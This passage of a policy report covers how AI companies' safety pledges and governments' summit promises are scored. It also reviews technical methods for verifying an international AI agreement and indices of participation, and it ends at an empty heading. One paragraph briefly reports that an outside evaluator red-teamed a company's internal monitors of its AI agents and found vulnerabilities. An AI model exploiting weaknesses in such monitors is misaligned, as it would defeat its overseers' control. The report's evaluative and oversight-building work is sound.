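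The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76%. If each had said yes at random about half the time, they would have agreed on about half the decisions, so their actual agreement was only about midway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague commitments. For example, the White House text asked companies to commit "generally" to protecting children. Meta received credit for this commitment because it works with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

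A single judgement can noticeably change the results. The paper gives the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company, which has a zero in the text but full marks in the table of scores. Its overall score is 37% or 47%, depending on which is right.

### Reports under the Hiroshima Code

The G7's reporting framework for the Hiroshima Code reduces one of these problems by using the same questions for every company. Since February 2025, developers have been able to complete a questionnaire on seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident management. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes each submission in full.

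Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, only the three highest-ranked, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had submitted reports. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, although they are also based in G7 countries. The three Chinese companies had not either, and the institute notes that they are based outside the G7. The framework therefore lacks comparable answers from the companies outsiders know least about.

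Specific answers are more useful because they can be checked. If a company writes that a named institute tested a particular model for two weeks before its release, a journalist can ask the institute, but nobody can disprove a claim that the company tests its models rigorously. Because companies write their own answers, publishing them makes false claims riskier but doesn't verify the rest.

### Two verdicts on Meta and Google DeepMind

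Two audits can score the same company differently without either being wrong. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a tracker whose scores also reflect safety research and other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% but Meta 5%.

Google DeepMind has published more safety research than Meta, but Stelling and colleagues scored only the commitments in each company's framework. Meta's framework describes specific ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe and makes more detailed commitments to monitor models after release. Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary language, such as a statement that it may update its safeguards "if deemed necessary".

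Even the one-point lead in the framework scores depends on a choice about weights. The audit has four parts:

| Part of the audit | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 23% | 22% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 27% | 21% |
| Treating risks | 20% | 27% |
| Governance | 15% | 12% |

With equal weights, Meta is slightly ahead. If the treatment of risks, which includes security and safeguards, counted double, Google DeepMind would lead by 22% to 21%. Double weighting could be justified because identifying a danger is of little use unless the company acts on it, but equal weights are also defensible.

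The Future of Life Institute assessed safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and evidence, but its own reviewers assigned the grades. They put Google DeepMind (C) ahead of Meta (C-). Both companies had updated their frameworks between the two assessments, so comparing the results doesn't isolate the effect of using different reviewers. Still, the comparison suggests that readers shouldn't put much weight on which of two closely ranked companies comes first.

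Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third in SaferAI's audit with 24%. The help may have improved the framework, taught G42 what the auditors would look for, or both.

### When a company says nothing

Most of these audits count a commitment as unkept when there is no public evidence that it was kept. Suppose 60 of 100 companies protect their model weights properly, but only 24 of them publish enough to prove it. An auditor would credit those 24 and give the other 76 a zero, even though 36 of the 76, nearly half, were keeping their promise. If those 36 then published their procedures, the overall score would rise from 24% to 60% without any improvement in security.

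Some secrecy is justified, since details of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them. Only one of the eight White House commitments asked companies to report publicly, so companies can fairly complain about being marked down in the audit for not publishing information they never promised to publish.

Wang and colleagues reply that companies made these promises in public and should be willing to provide public evidence. They also point out that at least one company had met each indicator on weight security, so others could probably disclose more without helping attackers. Stelling and colleagues similarly say they chose practices that companies ought to document. They publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers who disagree can change the scores.

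These replies justify asking for more disclosure, but not treating a low score as proof of unsafe conduct. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice or check what companies tell it. For instance, when it reports that Anthropic has "substantially implemented" its framework, it is relying on Anthropic's answer to the survey.

Information sharing is especially hard to audit because much of it happens in private. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed through the Frontier Model Forum to tell each other about threats, weaknesses and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had shared such information, but it did not say which companies had done so or what kinds of incident they had covered. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for sharing information, partly because of its agreement with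 the American AI institute. In the later survey, OpenAI said that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. These findings can both be correct, since a company can give a government access to its models without binding itself to report serious incidents.

Inspectors inside a company can learn things that they couldn't learn from its published documents. In early 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities that no review of Anthropic's framework could have revealed. METR also reviewed the company's reports on the risks of sabotage and automated research.

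Companies can still refuse such access or limit its scope. Under the version of Anthropic's framework that Stelling and colleagues examined, the yearly outside review covered whether the company followed its procedures, not whether those procedures kept risks low. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers, and OpenAI said that outside testing of one model finished only after the model was in broad use within the company. American companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of December 2026, and those auditors could face the same limits.

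### Promises by governments

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has scored governments' summit promises since the 1990s. It selects some of the commitments from each G7 summit and checks what members have done by the next one. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or doing the opposite. The group averages these scores and converts them to percentages, so that −1 becomes 0% and 0 becomes 50%.

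This method has the advantage of judging each country separately. But a government that starts work on every promise and finishes none scores 50%, which a reader could easily mistake for having kept half of them. The method also gives a promise to hold a meeting as much weight as a promise to pass a law, and does little to show whether a government acted because of the summit.

The separate AI summits appear to have no comparable public scorecard. The following table uses the G7 Research Group's scale to rate how well each group of governments, as a whole, kept some of the promises made there.

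| Promise | What happened | Possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023: government agencies will test new models before release | Slow access at first, then some joint tests | 0 |
| Seoul, 2024: aim to propose thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit | No thresholds in the Paris statement | −1 or 0 |
| Seoul, 2024: support further scientific reports on AI risk | New editions in 2025 and 2026 | +1 |
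| Seoul, 2024: "common dedication" to cooperation | Almost any conduct would satisfy it | None |

The score for the promise on thresholds depends on how strictly an auditor reads it. An official who attended two workshops on the subject could say the work is in progress, but an auditor who expected a published proposal would call it a failure.

The promise to support scientific reports is the clearest success. The UK government recorded that all the signatories had resolved to support future reports. But a collective score would give the same +1 to a country that sent experts and money as to a country that sent neither. "Common dedication" has no defined test. The phrase comes from a declaration by the leaders of ten countries and the EU, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

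Governments could also audit the promises that companies make to them, because they know whether they received what they were promised. At Bletchley Park, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had reportedly not given Britain's institute this access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). That information came from Politico, not from an official report on the pledge.

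Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department whether voluntary commitments were enough, given these problems with access. The department replied that the new agreements from Seoul "speak for themselves". A government that has just hosted a summit has an interest in presenting it as a success, and if it criticises a company in public, its testers could be denied the access they still hope to get. An independent scorer would have less to lose, but it would need the government to publish which models its testers had received, when, and for how long.

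## Technical evidence on verifying an AI agreement

Outside auditors of voluntary promises have to rely on what companies disclose. Treaty inspectors could demand much more, but a state that signed in bad faith would try much harder than a company to mislead them. No agreement in force sets a limit on frontier AI for inspectors to check, so the evidence on verification comes from engineering designs, laboratory tests on single chips and a few pilot projects.

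### What an inspector would need to establish

An inspector has to establish how much compute a state has, where it is, what the state uses it for, and whether the resulting models met the agreed tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work in a similar way. Inspectors have to confirm that declared uses of compute are true and within the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. Even a perfect check of declared chips would do little to verify compliance if a state has enough undeclared chips elsewhere.

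The ratings of cost and intrusiveness below are rough, because few researchers have estimated either.

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness | Cost | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Usable now | Low | Moderate |
| Satellite images and power data | Where large sites are | Usable now | Low | Low for images, higher for electricity records |
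| On-site inspection | How many chips a site has, and whether they stay there | Usable now, with access | Hundreds of inspectors or more | High |
| Partial re-computation | Whether a declared training run happened as described | Pilots | A small share of the original compute, plus a secure facility | High without strong confidentiality |
| Devices near chips | Whether chips are doing the declared work | Prototypes and designs | Low for a prototype, unknown at scale | Moderate |
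| Features inside chips | Location and use of each chip | Years away | High, and may require new chips | Low to moderate |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Usable now | Low | High for staff |

### Shavit's proposal of 2023

Much of the later work builds on a design by Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was an AI model). It combines three of these methods:

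1. At random moments, software built into each chip takes a snapshot of the part of the AI model in the chip's memory and stores a hash of it. A hash is a short code computed from data, and almost any change to the data produces a different code.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the stored hashes, and ask for the transcript that matches each one. They then check that the transcript is genuine and that the run it describes was allowed.

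Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that inspectors had a complete list to choose from.

Assuming 10 million chips worldwide, Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, would have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. There are now about 20.2 million chips, according to Epoch AI's data, and for that number Shavit's formula gives about 460 inspectors. For the limit of 10²⁴ operations in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, it gives about 4,600, because a smaller run leaves traces on fewer chips. Both figures assume that the chips are as fast as Shavit expected.

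The design also depends on chips with secure logging software, and Shavit acknowledged that many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold lacked the necessary hardware features.

### How many records to check

Random sampling lets inspectors check a very large archive for violations by examining a small part of it. Suppose a data centre keeps a million records of what its chips did, and 1% of them show a violation. If an inspector checks 300 records at random, the chance that all of them are clean is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

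The result would be almost the same for a billion records, because it depends on the share of records that show a violation. If that share falls to 0.1%, the inspector needs about 3,000 checks for the same confidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding a violation.

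This calculation assumes that the operator cannot predict which records the inspector will choose, and cannot change them afterwards. If the operator hands over hashes of all the records before the inspector chooses, the inspector can detect any later changes. The calculation also assumes that the inspector recognises any violation in the records checked. If the inspector does so only half the time, the chance of detecting a violation with 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%.

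The assumption most likely to fail is that the archive is complete. If the violation took place on chips that kept no records, an inspector could not find it by checking more records. Sampling is also better at detecting long training runs, which appear in many records, than brief events. If only one record in a million showed that someone had copied a finished model, 300 checks would have a 0.03% chance of finding it.

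### Counting chips and finding data centres

Chip records are the best way to learn how much compute a state has, because few companies can make the parts. Chip design and manufacturing are concentrated, and only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory that leading AI chips use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors could therefore follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site.

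Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million existing chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. If these chips were all H100s in one place, running at 40% of their maximum speed, they could perform 10²⁵ operations in about seven hours. They are more likely to be scattered among many owners, so this is an upper limit on what a cheat could have.

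Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the sites of only 15% of the world's AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. Satellite images can help locate chips because large data centres have distinctive cooling equipment. One image classifier detected every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. It missed all four of the smaller ones, but that is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies can probably do better than public research.

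Electricity records have a similar limit. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to examine one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses also use about 0.1 megawatts. Power use alone does not distinguish AI from other constant loads, such as cryptocurrency mining.

These blind spots matter more if the treaty's threshold is low. At the same efficiency, a site with 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so inspectors enforcing that limit could ignore it. The same site would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a month. The low limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would therefore require inspectors to find much smaller sites than a 10²⁶ limit would.

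Deliberate concealment makes all of this less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide. They think finding hidden capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail as thresholds drop. But if governments tracked all new chips, inspectors would have to search only for chips made before the agreement began.

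In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart (2024) likewise expect chip tracking to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Developers can increasingly train one model across several small sites, which a search for large buildings could miss.

### Visiting data centres

On-site inspection is the simplest way to check declared chips. Scher and Thiergart write that it could begin immediately if states allowed it. Inspectors would count the chips, note their serial numbers and install cameras to ensure none left the building. Scher and Thiergart also argue that such access can often replace technology that does not exist yet.

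Inspectors can confirm where chips are much more easily than what the chips are doing. A rack training a banned model would look the same to a visitor as an identical rack answering customers' questions. But an inspector can confirm that a rack has no power without learning anything about the owner's models. A complete halt at declared sites would therefore be easier to verify than a rule that allowed some training and banned the rest.

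To find out what the chips are doing, inspectors need access to code, data or measurements, which again conflicts with protecting commercial and military secrets. Most recent research tries to reduce this conflict.

### Re-running part of the work

Partial re-computation checks a developer's account of a training run by repeating part of the run. The developer saves intermediate versions of the model and commits to hashes of them. An inspector picks a stretch of training at random, starts from the saved version before it, repeats the declared steps and compares the result with the next saved version.

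Repeating a sample of a training run takes much less compute than repeating the whole run. If a run of 10²⁶ operations is divided into 100,000 equal segments, repeating 300 of them takes 0.3% of the original compute, or 3 × 10²³ operations. That is about what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, a leading model in 2020.

*OVIG* (2026) and *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) apply the method to companies that train models for customers. In *OVIG*, a committee replays randomly chosen stretches of the training, and the company is paid only if all of them pass. Different machines round numbers differently, so an honest repetition rarely matches the original exactly. *Trusting What You Cannot See* therefore allows a small numerical difference in the repeated calculation, and it uses hashes to check that nobody has altered the records.

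If that tolerance is too loose, a false record may pass. If it is so tight that one honest record in 1,000 fails, an inspector who checks 300 records has a 26% chance of wrongly suspecting an honest state. Inspectors would need a way to repeat a failed check before anyone made an accusation.

The two sides also have to agree on which computers will repeat the work. The developer does not want its model on an inspector's computers, and the inspector has little reason to trust the developer's computers. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order". *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that each side supply its own computers, run the same calculation and compare results, with controls on what information leaves the facility.

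Inspectors can use re-computation to confirm that a declared run happened as described, but this does not rule out other activity on the chips. To rule that out, they need some measure of everything the chips did.

### Devices near the chips

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose a device that records everything entering or leaving a data centre. It would hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspector, who could later demand the matching data for a check in a secure facility. A passive splitter on the cable would let the operator confirm that nothing except hashes reached the inspector. Neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other.

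The device is meant to make it infeasible to send a secretly trained model out of the building through the monitored cables. It depends on physical security to ensure there are no other routes, and it would not stop the hidden training run itself. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. They have published a design but no test results.

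Power sensors have produced more evidence. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of activity. Their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models absent from its training data. Training stands out mainly because the chip's power use changes briefly each time it updates the model.

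They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises. For the fourth, it caught between 48% and 88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule. They added that rule to deal with this disguise, so the higher figure is weaker evidence of how well the classifier would catch untested disguises.

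Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the permitted work and flagged anything different, rather than training a detector to recognize cheating. On one H200 GPU, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

This is the most encouraging test result so far, but it came from one chip running a very small model, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapted to the monitor. The method also depends on a trustworthy reference recording. If prohibited work contaminates the recording, the monitor can miss later violations with no sign that it is failing.

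False alarms would become a problem at scale. At the same false-alarm rate, monitors on every chip in a 100,000-chip data centre would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. That rate is uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm. Combining readings from many chips should reduce the problem, but nobody has shown by how much. Inspectors would also need to know whether detected training was allowed, which they cannot determine from a power reading.

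Sensors that the inspector owns have an important advantage over the measurements chips already report, which pass through software that a dishonest operator could use to falsify them. These built-in measurements are therefore better suited to checking a company that has little reason to cheat than to checking a rival state. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used them to detect training without slowing the chips. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, their method was about 98% accurate on average, but only 43% accurate in the hardest case.

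### Features inside the chips

Chips could eventually do some of this monitoring themselves. A chip could prove roughly where it is by replying to trusted servers, because no signal travels faster than light. A reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's request must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. This proof is reliable only if the chip's digital key stays secret, since anyone with a copy could reply from somewhere else.

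A chip could also count its own operations or stop when a licence ran out. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a design with 10,000 small security circuits, which would take up less than 1% of an H100. Fitting them on the chip is therefore less of an obstacle than making them withstand an owner who has unlimited physical access and perhaps the resources of a government. Ansari argues that it is enough if inspectors can detect tampering afterwards.

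Another option is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. Training one model across many groups requires much more communication than answering text questions does. Scher and Thiergart suggest fast connections within groups of, for example, 128 chips and slow ones between groups. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code. It would be less useful if training methods came to need less communication.

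### Asking the people involved

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and they can uncover violations at any stage, from a secret chip purchase to a falsified test. Baker and colleagues consider them relatively simple and nearly ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

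Suppose that each person who knows about a violation has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is then 87% if 100 people know and 33% if 20 know, so a large secret project is riskier than a small one for a government that cheats. But people in the same project are not independent, since a government can threaten all of them at once or choose only those it trusts. As AI systems do more of the research, fewer people may need to know about a violation, which would make a report less likely.

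These methods reveal less about a company's technology than access to its computers would, but they put more pressure on individuals. Baker and colleagues warn that better lie detection could be abused, and they recommend narrow whistleblower programmes limited to questions about the agreed rules. National intelligence agencies could look for the same evidence without permission, but might be unable to show it to other members.

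### Linking a test result to the right model

A treaty that requires safety tests also has to ensure that the tested model is the one in use. Some recent chips have a protected area that runs only approved code. A developer could load its model there, an inspector could supply the test, and each could keep its material secret from the other. Comparing hashes of the tested and deployed models would show whether the developer deployed the same model. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of this method soon but doubted that existing chips could resist a well-resourced state.

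According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research group FAR.AI, current methods could prove which version of a model is running. Such proof is also useful commercially, because a company may want to know whether an insider has altered its model. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that would sign a model's outputs in a way others could verify.

Even perfect proof of a model's identity would not make the test a good one, since the testers may have missed a dangerous ability. This is more a scientific problem than a verification problem, but a treaty would face both.

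### Trials in working data centres

The devices have had little testing as parts of a complete system. Two engineering firms, Amodo and Lucid Computing, are trying to change that. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that the company is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-computation on a rack of H200s.

Lucid is installing equipment on 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* says that the institute's team will plan the attacks on the system and that the results will be public even if they are bad. The project will last 18 months and has not yet reported results. Its targets include detecting unauthorised movement of the chips and estimating their total work to within 10% from their power use.

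A 10% margin would be useful at this scale but may be too wide for a large site. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, it equals the work of 10,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁵ operations in about a month. Inspectors would have to combine the power estimate with other checks to account for that computation.

Both firms build verification technology and would benefit from more spending on it. Lucid nevertheless says that its system is not ready for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to extend it from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also cites a review in which Amodo found good progress on the algorithms but rated physical security and the security of re-computation servers as not on track.

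### What better devices would not solve

Most of these designs do not cover hidden data centres. Cankaya concedes this in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* and considers it more of a political problem than a technical one. Devices in declared data centres could help indirectly, by making it more useful for inspectors to focus on the chips that remain unaccounted for.

Even if every device works, treaty members would have to keep lowering the threshold as training methods improve, and inspectors would have to monitor more sites, including smaller ones. A verification system's useful life therefore depends partly on how fast research into training methods advances, and the system may not cover that research.

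Controls on training also come too late for a dangerous model that already exists. Shavit points out that people can copy a finished model without detection and run it on ordinary computers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) covers only unauthorised development and leaves unauthorised use, such as in nuclear command systems, to later work. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

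### How soon verification could work

Optimists think the main obstacle is a lack of effort. Harack and colleagues, at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimate that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they worked on it seriously. States would need to install special-purpose devices and build a data centre that both sides had checked. In a later essay in *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that such tools could make rules credible without requiring states or companies to reveal their secrets.

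Scher and Thiergart were also hopeful. In 2024 they judged that states could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, but this assumed strong political will and physical access, and they thought most of the technical methods needed years of research. They estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor, which could be added to existing chips, in under two years. In April 2026 Ansari still classed that technology among ideas without working prototypes. The estimate was of how long the work would take once someone did it, so the lack of a prototype does not refute it, but it does show that such estimates can mislead if read as forecasts of when a technology will be ready.

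Ansari is more sceptical about timing. Of the 20 hardware mechanisms in the review, those most useful for a treaty are the least developed. Features inside chips would need 18 months to four years of development, then about four more years to become common enough. If work began now, they would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then chip production may be less concentrated, making it harder to get the features into every chip.

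Baker and colleagues fall between these positions. They found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, and think six largely independent layers of verification could each eventually provide meaningful evidence. But they expect states could evade the layers that rely on chips and devices until research makes substantial progress. In July 2026, staff at leading AI companies wrote in an open letter, quoted by Fortune (2026), that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress".

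These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different tasks. With enough access, inspectors could start counting declared chips or confirming a shutdown almost at once. It will probably be several more years before they can check which training runs a rival is carrying out without also learning its secrets. Nobody gives a date by which inspectors could rule out a well-hidden site.

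Rival states would also have to trust the same equipment, which is easier if they help to build and test it. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by American, Chinese and other researchers, calls for work on verification methods that both countries could trust. One precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In 1974 the two governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of such tests, but they ratified it only in 1990, after agreeing on how to verify it.

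## Building indicators of participation and adherence

Inspectors cannot yet check what a rival state is training, so anyone tracking coordination on frontier AI has to rely mostly on public records. Several research groups already use such records to score countries, but the scores are little help in judging whether an agreement changed what any developer did. Finding that out would require separate indicators for participation, adherence and effect.

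### What existing indices measure

The AGILE Index, published by a group of Chinese research institutes, comes closest to counting participation. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, scored 40 countries on 43 indicators. One indicator gives credit for joining nine international texts and events, including the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul statement. Another counts membership of the ISO/IEC committee on AI. Together, the two indicators make up less than 4% of the total score.

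The list has nine items, none of them a binding treaty, and it leaves out the Council of Europe convention, which was already open for signature. One item is the first meeting of the network of AI safety institutes, so China loses points for being outside a group made up mostly of American allies.

The AGILE Index also scores "governance effectiveness", but with measures such as public trust in AI, the share of women among AI researchers and the number of popular open models a country has released. A country can therefore raise its score by releasing more open models, including dangerous ones.

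The Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 135 countries, comes closer to measuring adherence because it separates having a policy from carrying it out. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke et al., 2026) reports that 126 governments have made some commitment, but that only 55% of the cases where a policy is active show evidence of implementation. The index assesses governments rather than companies. Its indicators are drawn from UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, but *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams et al., 2026) lists none for the part of the recommendation on international cooperation.

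Fudan University's index gives equal weight to capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. Among other things, it rewards the supply of open-weight models and digital assistance to poorer countries (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Global AI Governance Index (2026)*).

| Index | First place | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGILE, 2025 | China | Second | First |
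| Fudan, 2026 | United States | 77.5 | 71.4 |
| Responsible AI, 2026 | Norway (74.7) | 53.3 | 43.6 |

The two indices that put China first or second come from institutions with Chinese government support, while the Responsible AI index receives funding from the Canadian and British governments. This funding is worth disclosing, but the choice of indicators probably explains more of the difference in China's rank. Capability makes up a quarter of Fudan's score, whereas the Responsible AI index deducts points when a government itself uses AI in unacceptable ways. The Responsible AI index places China fifth in Asia, behind the Kyrgyz Republic, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. Neither ranking provides much evidence of how safely either country builds frontier models.

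The OECD (2026) published its own index in February and lists international cooperation as one of the index's five policy areas. It also keeps a database of national AI policies. Such databases are useful for finding a law, but the number of laws is a poor measure of how strict they are. Stanford HAI found that American state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills while federal policy moved towards deregulation, so a count of American laws would have risen despite the federal shift.

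All of these indices lag behind events. The evidence in the Responsible AI index stops in September 2025, ten months before the report came out, and most of AGILE's policy data stops in March 2025. Neither covers the Shanghai organisation, the Call for Control or any of the three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026.

### Forecasts of a treaty

Forecasting sites, which combine the public's estimates of how likely future events are, react faster. Three of their questions are relevant to an AI treaty, but the latest available figures all predate the autumn summits.

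| Question | Date of figure | Probability | Implied chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and China party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development by 2030 | August 2025 | 16% | About 4% |
| US and China agree to limit frontier AI before 2029 | June 2026 | 9% | About 4% |
| International moratorium on frontier AGI before 2034 | March 2026 | 23% | About 3% |

The first figure comes from Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, the second from a question list on Metaculus, and the third from Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, a market with few traders. The last column assumes the chance is the same every year. On that assumption, the three forecasts nearly agree, although 23% looks much more hopeful than 9%. They should not agree quite this closely, because a moratorium with serious enforcement is a stricter condition than a limit.

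Converting to a yearly rate also helps to separate the effect of news from the effect of time passing. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* showed a 20% chance by 2030 in October 2024 and 16% in August 2025. The shorter time left would have lowered the forecast to about 17% even if the yearly chance had stayed the same, so little of the drop suggests growing pessimism.

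A related forecast gives the probability that the two countries will have *signed* such a treaty before 2030. It fell further, from 35% in December 2024 (Metaculus, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*) to 26% in August 2025. The later page listed only two forecasters, compared with 140 for the question about being party to a treaty, so the fall may reflect one person's change of mind. A tracker that uses forecasts should publish the number of forecasters beside each probability.

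### Weighting members by what they control

A participation measure for frontier AI should give more weight to the states that could build it. One way to do this is to add up the signatories' shares of frontier compute. The United States has 75% and China has 15%, according to the figures given earlier. Abecassis and colleagues estimate the EU's share at 5%, which leaves about 5% for everyone else. These estimates come from different datasets, and nobody has published a reliable share for every small country, so the table gives ranges.

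The last column weights participation differently, by counting how many of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index are based in a signatory state, or in the EU if the EU itself signed. Five of the nine are American, three are Chinese and one, Mistral, is French.

| Text | Countries | Share of frontier compute | Leading developers hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | 90 | 95–100% | 9 |
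| Paris summit statement (2025) | About 60 | 15–25% | 4 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (2026) | 38 | 15–20% | 3 |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 | 95–100% | 9 |
| Seoul statement (2024) | 27 | 80–85% | 6 |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | 20, plus the EU | 80–85% | 6 |
| Call for Control (2026) | 20 | Under 10% | 0 |
| Paris declaration (2026) | 9 | Under 10% | 1 |

Weighting participation by compute changes the order considerably. The Paris summit statement has more than twice as many countries as the Bletchley Declaration but covers at most a quarter of frontier compute, because the United States refused to sign it. The Shanghai organisation has more signatories than the Council of Europe convention but only about a fifth to a quarter of the compute.

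The choice of weight also affects the scores. If the tracker used each country's share of the notable models of 2025, the United States would count for 55% and China for 33%. The convention would then score at most twice as much as the Shanghai organisation, instead of at least four times as much. According to AI News, the United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. Weighting by data centres would be worse, because a small server hall would count as much as a frontier training site.

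Even with weighting, the New Delhi declaration ties for first, although it contains no requirements or requests for frontier developers. The tracker therefore has to test the depth of each text's commitments before adding up shares. Only three of the eight texts include a concrete step on frontier safety. Excluding the Biden administration's endorsement of the Seoul statement, the governments behind those three texts control at most 10% of frontier compute.

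A single member can also account for a high share. An agreement between the United States and Iceland would score at least 75%, but it would in effect be American domestic policy. The tracker should therefore state separately whether the United States and China have both joined.

State weights also leave out companies that sign for themselves. The 2026 Paris declaration covers only one leading developer through its government, but OpenAI and Anthropic signed it directly. At least five of the nine developers have also signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which would not appear in a table of treaties.

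### Counting the European Union

Participation totals depend on whether the EU is counted as one participant or as its 27 member states. On Overheid.nl's list, which counts the EU once, the Council of Europe convention has 21 signatories, fewer than the 38 of the Shanghai organisation. Counting the member states instead raises the convention's total to 47 and puts it ahead.

How the EU is counted affects the ratification rate even more. Only the EU has ratified the convention, so the rate is one in 21, or 5%. If the EU counts as 27 states, the rate becomes 27 in 47, or 57%.

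Whether to count the EU as one party or 27 countries depends on what the indicator measures. Under the convention's terms, the EU counts as one party toward entry into force. For the number of countries where the rules will apply, 27 is the better count. Weighting by compute mostly avoids this choice, because the EU has about 5% of frontier compute either way. The convention's signatories hold 80–85% of the world's frontier compute, while the EU, the only signatory to have ratified, holds about 5%.

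### Scoring the effect of an agreement

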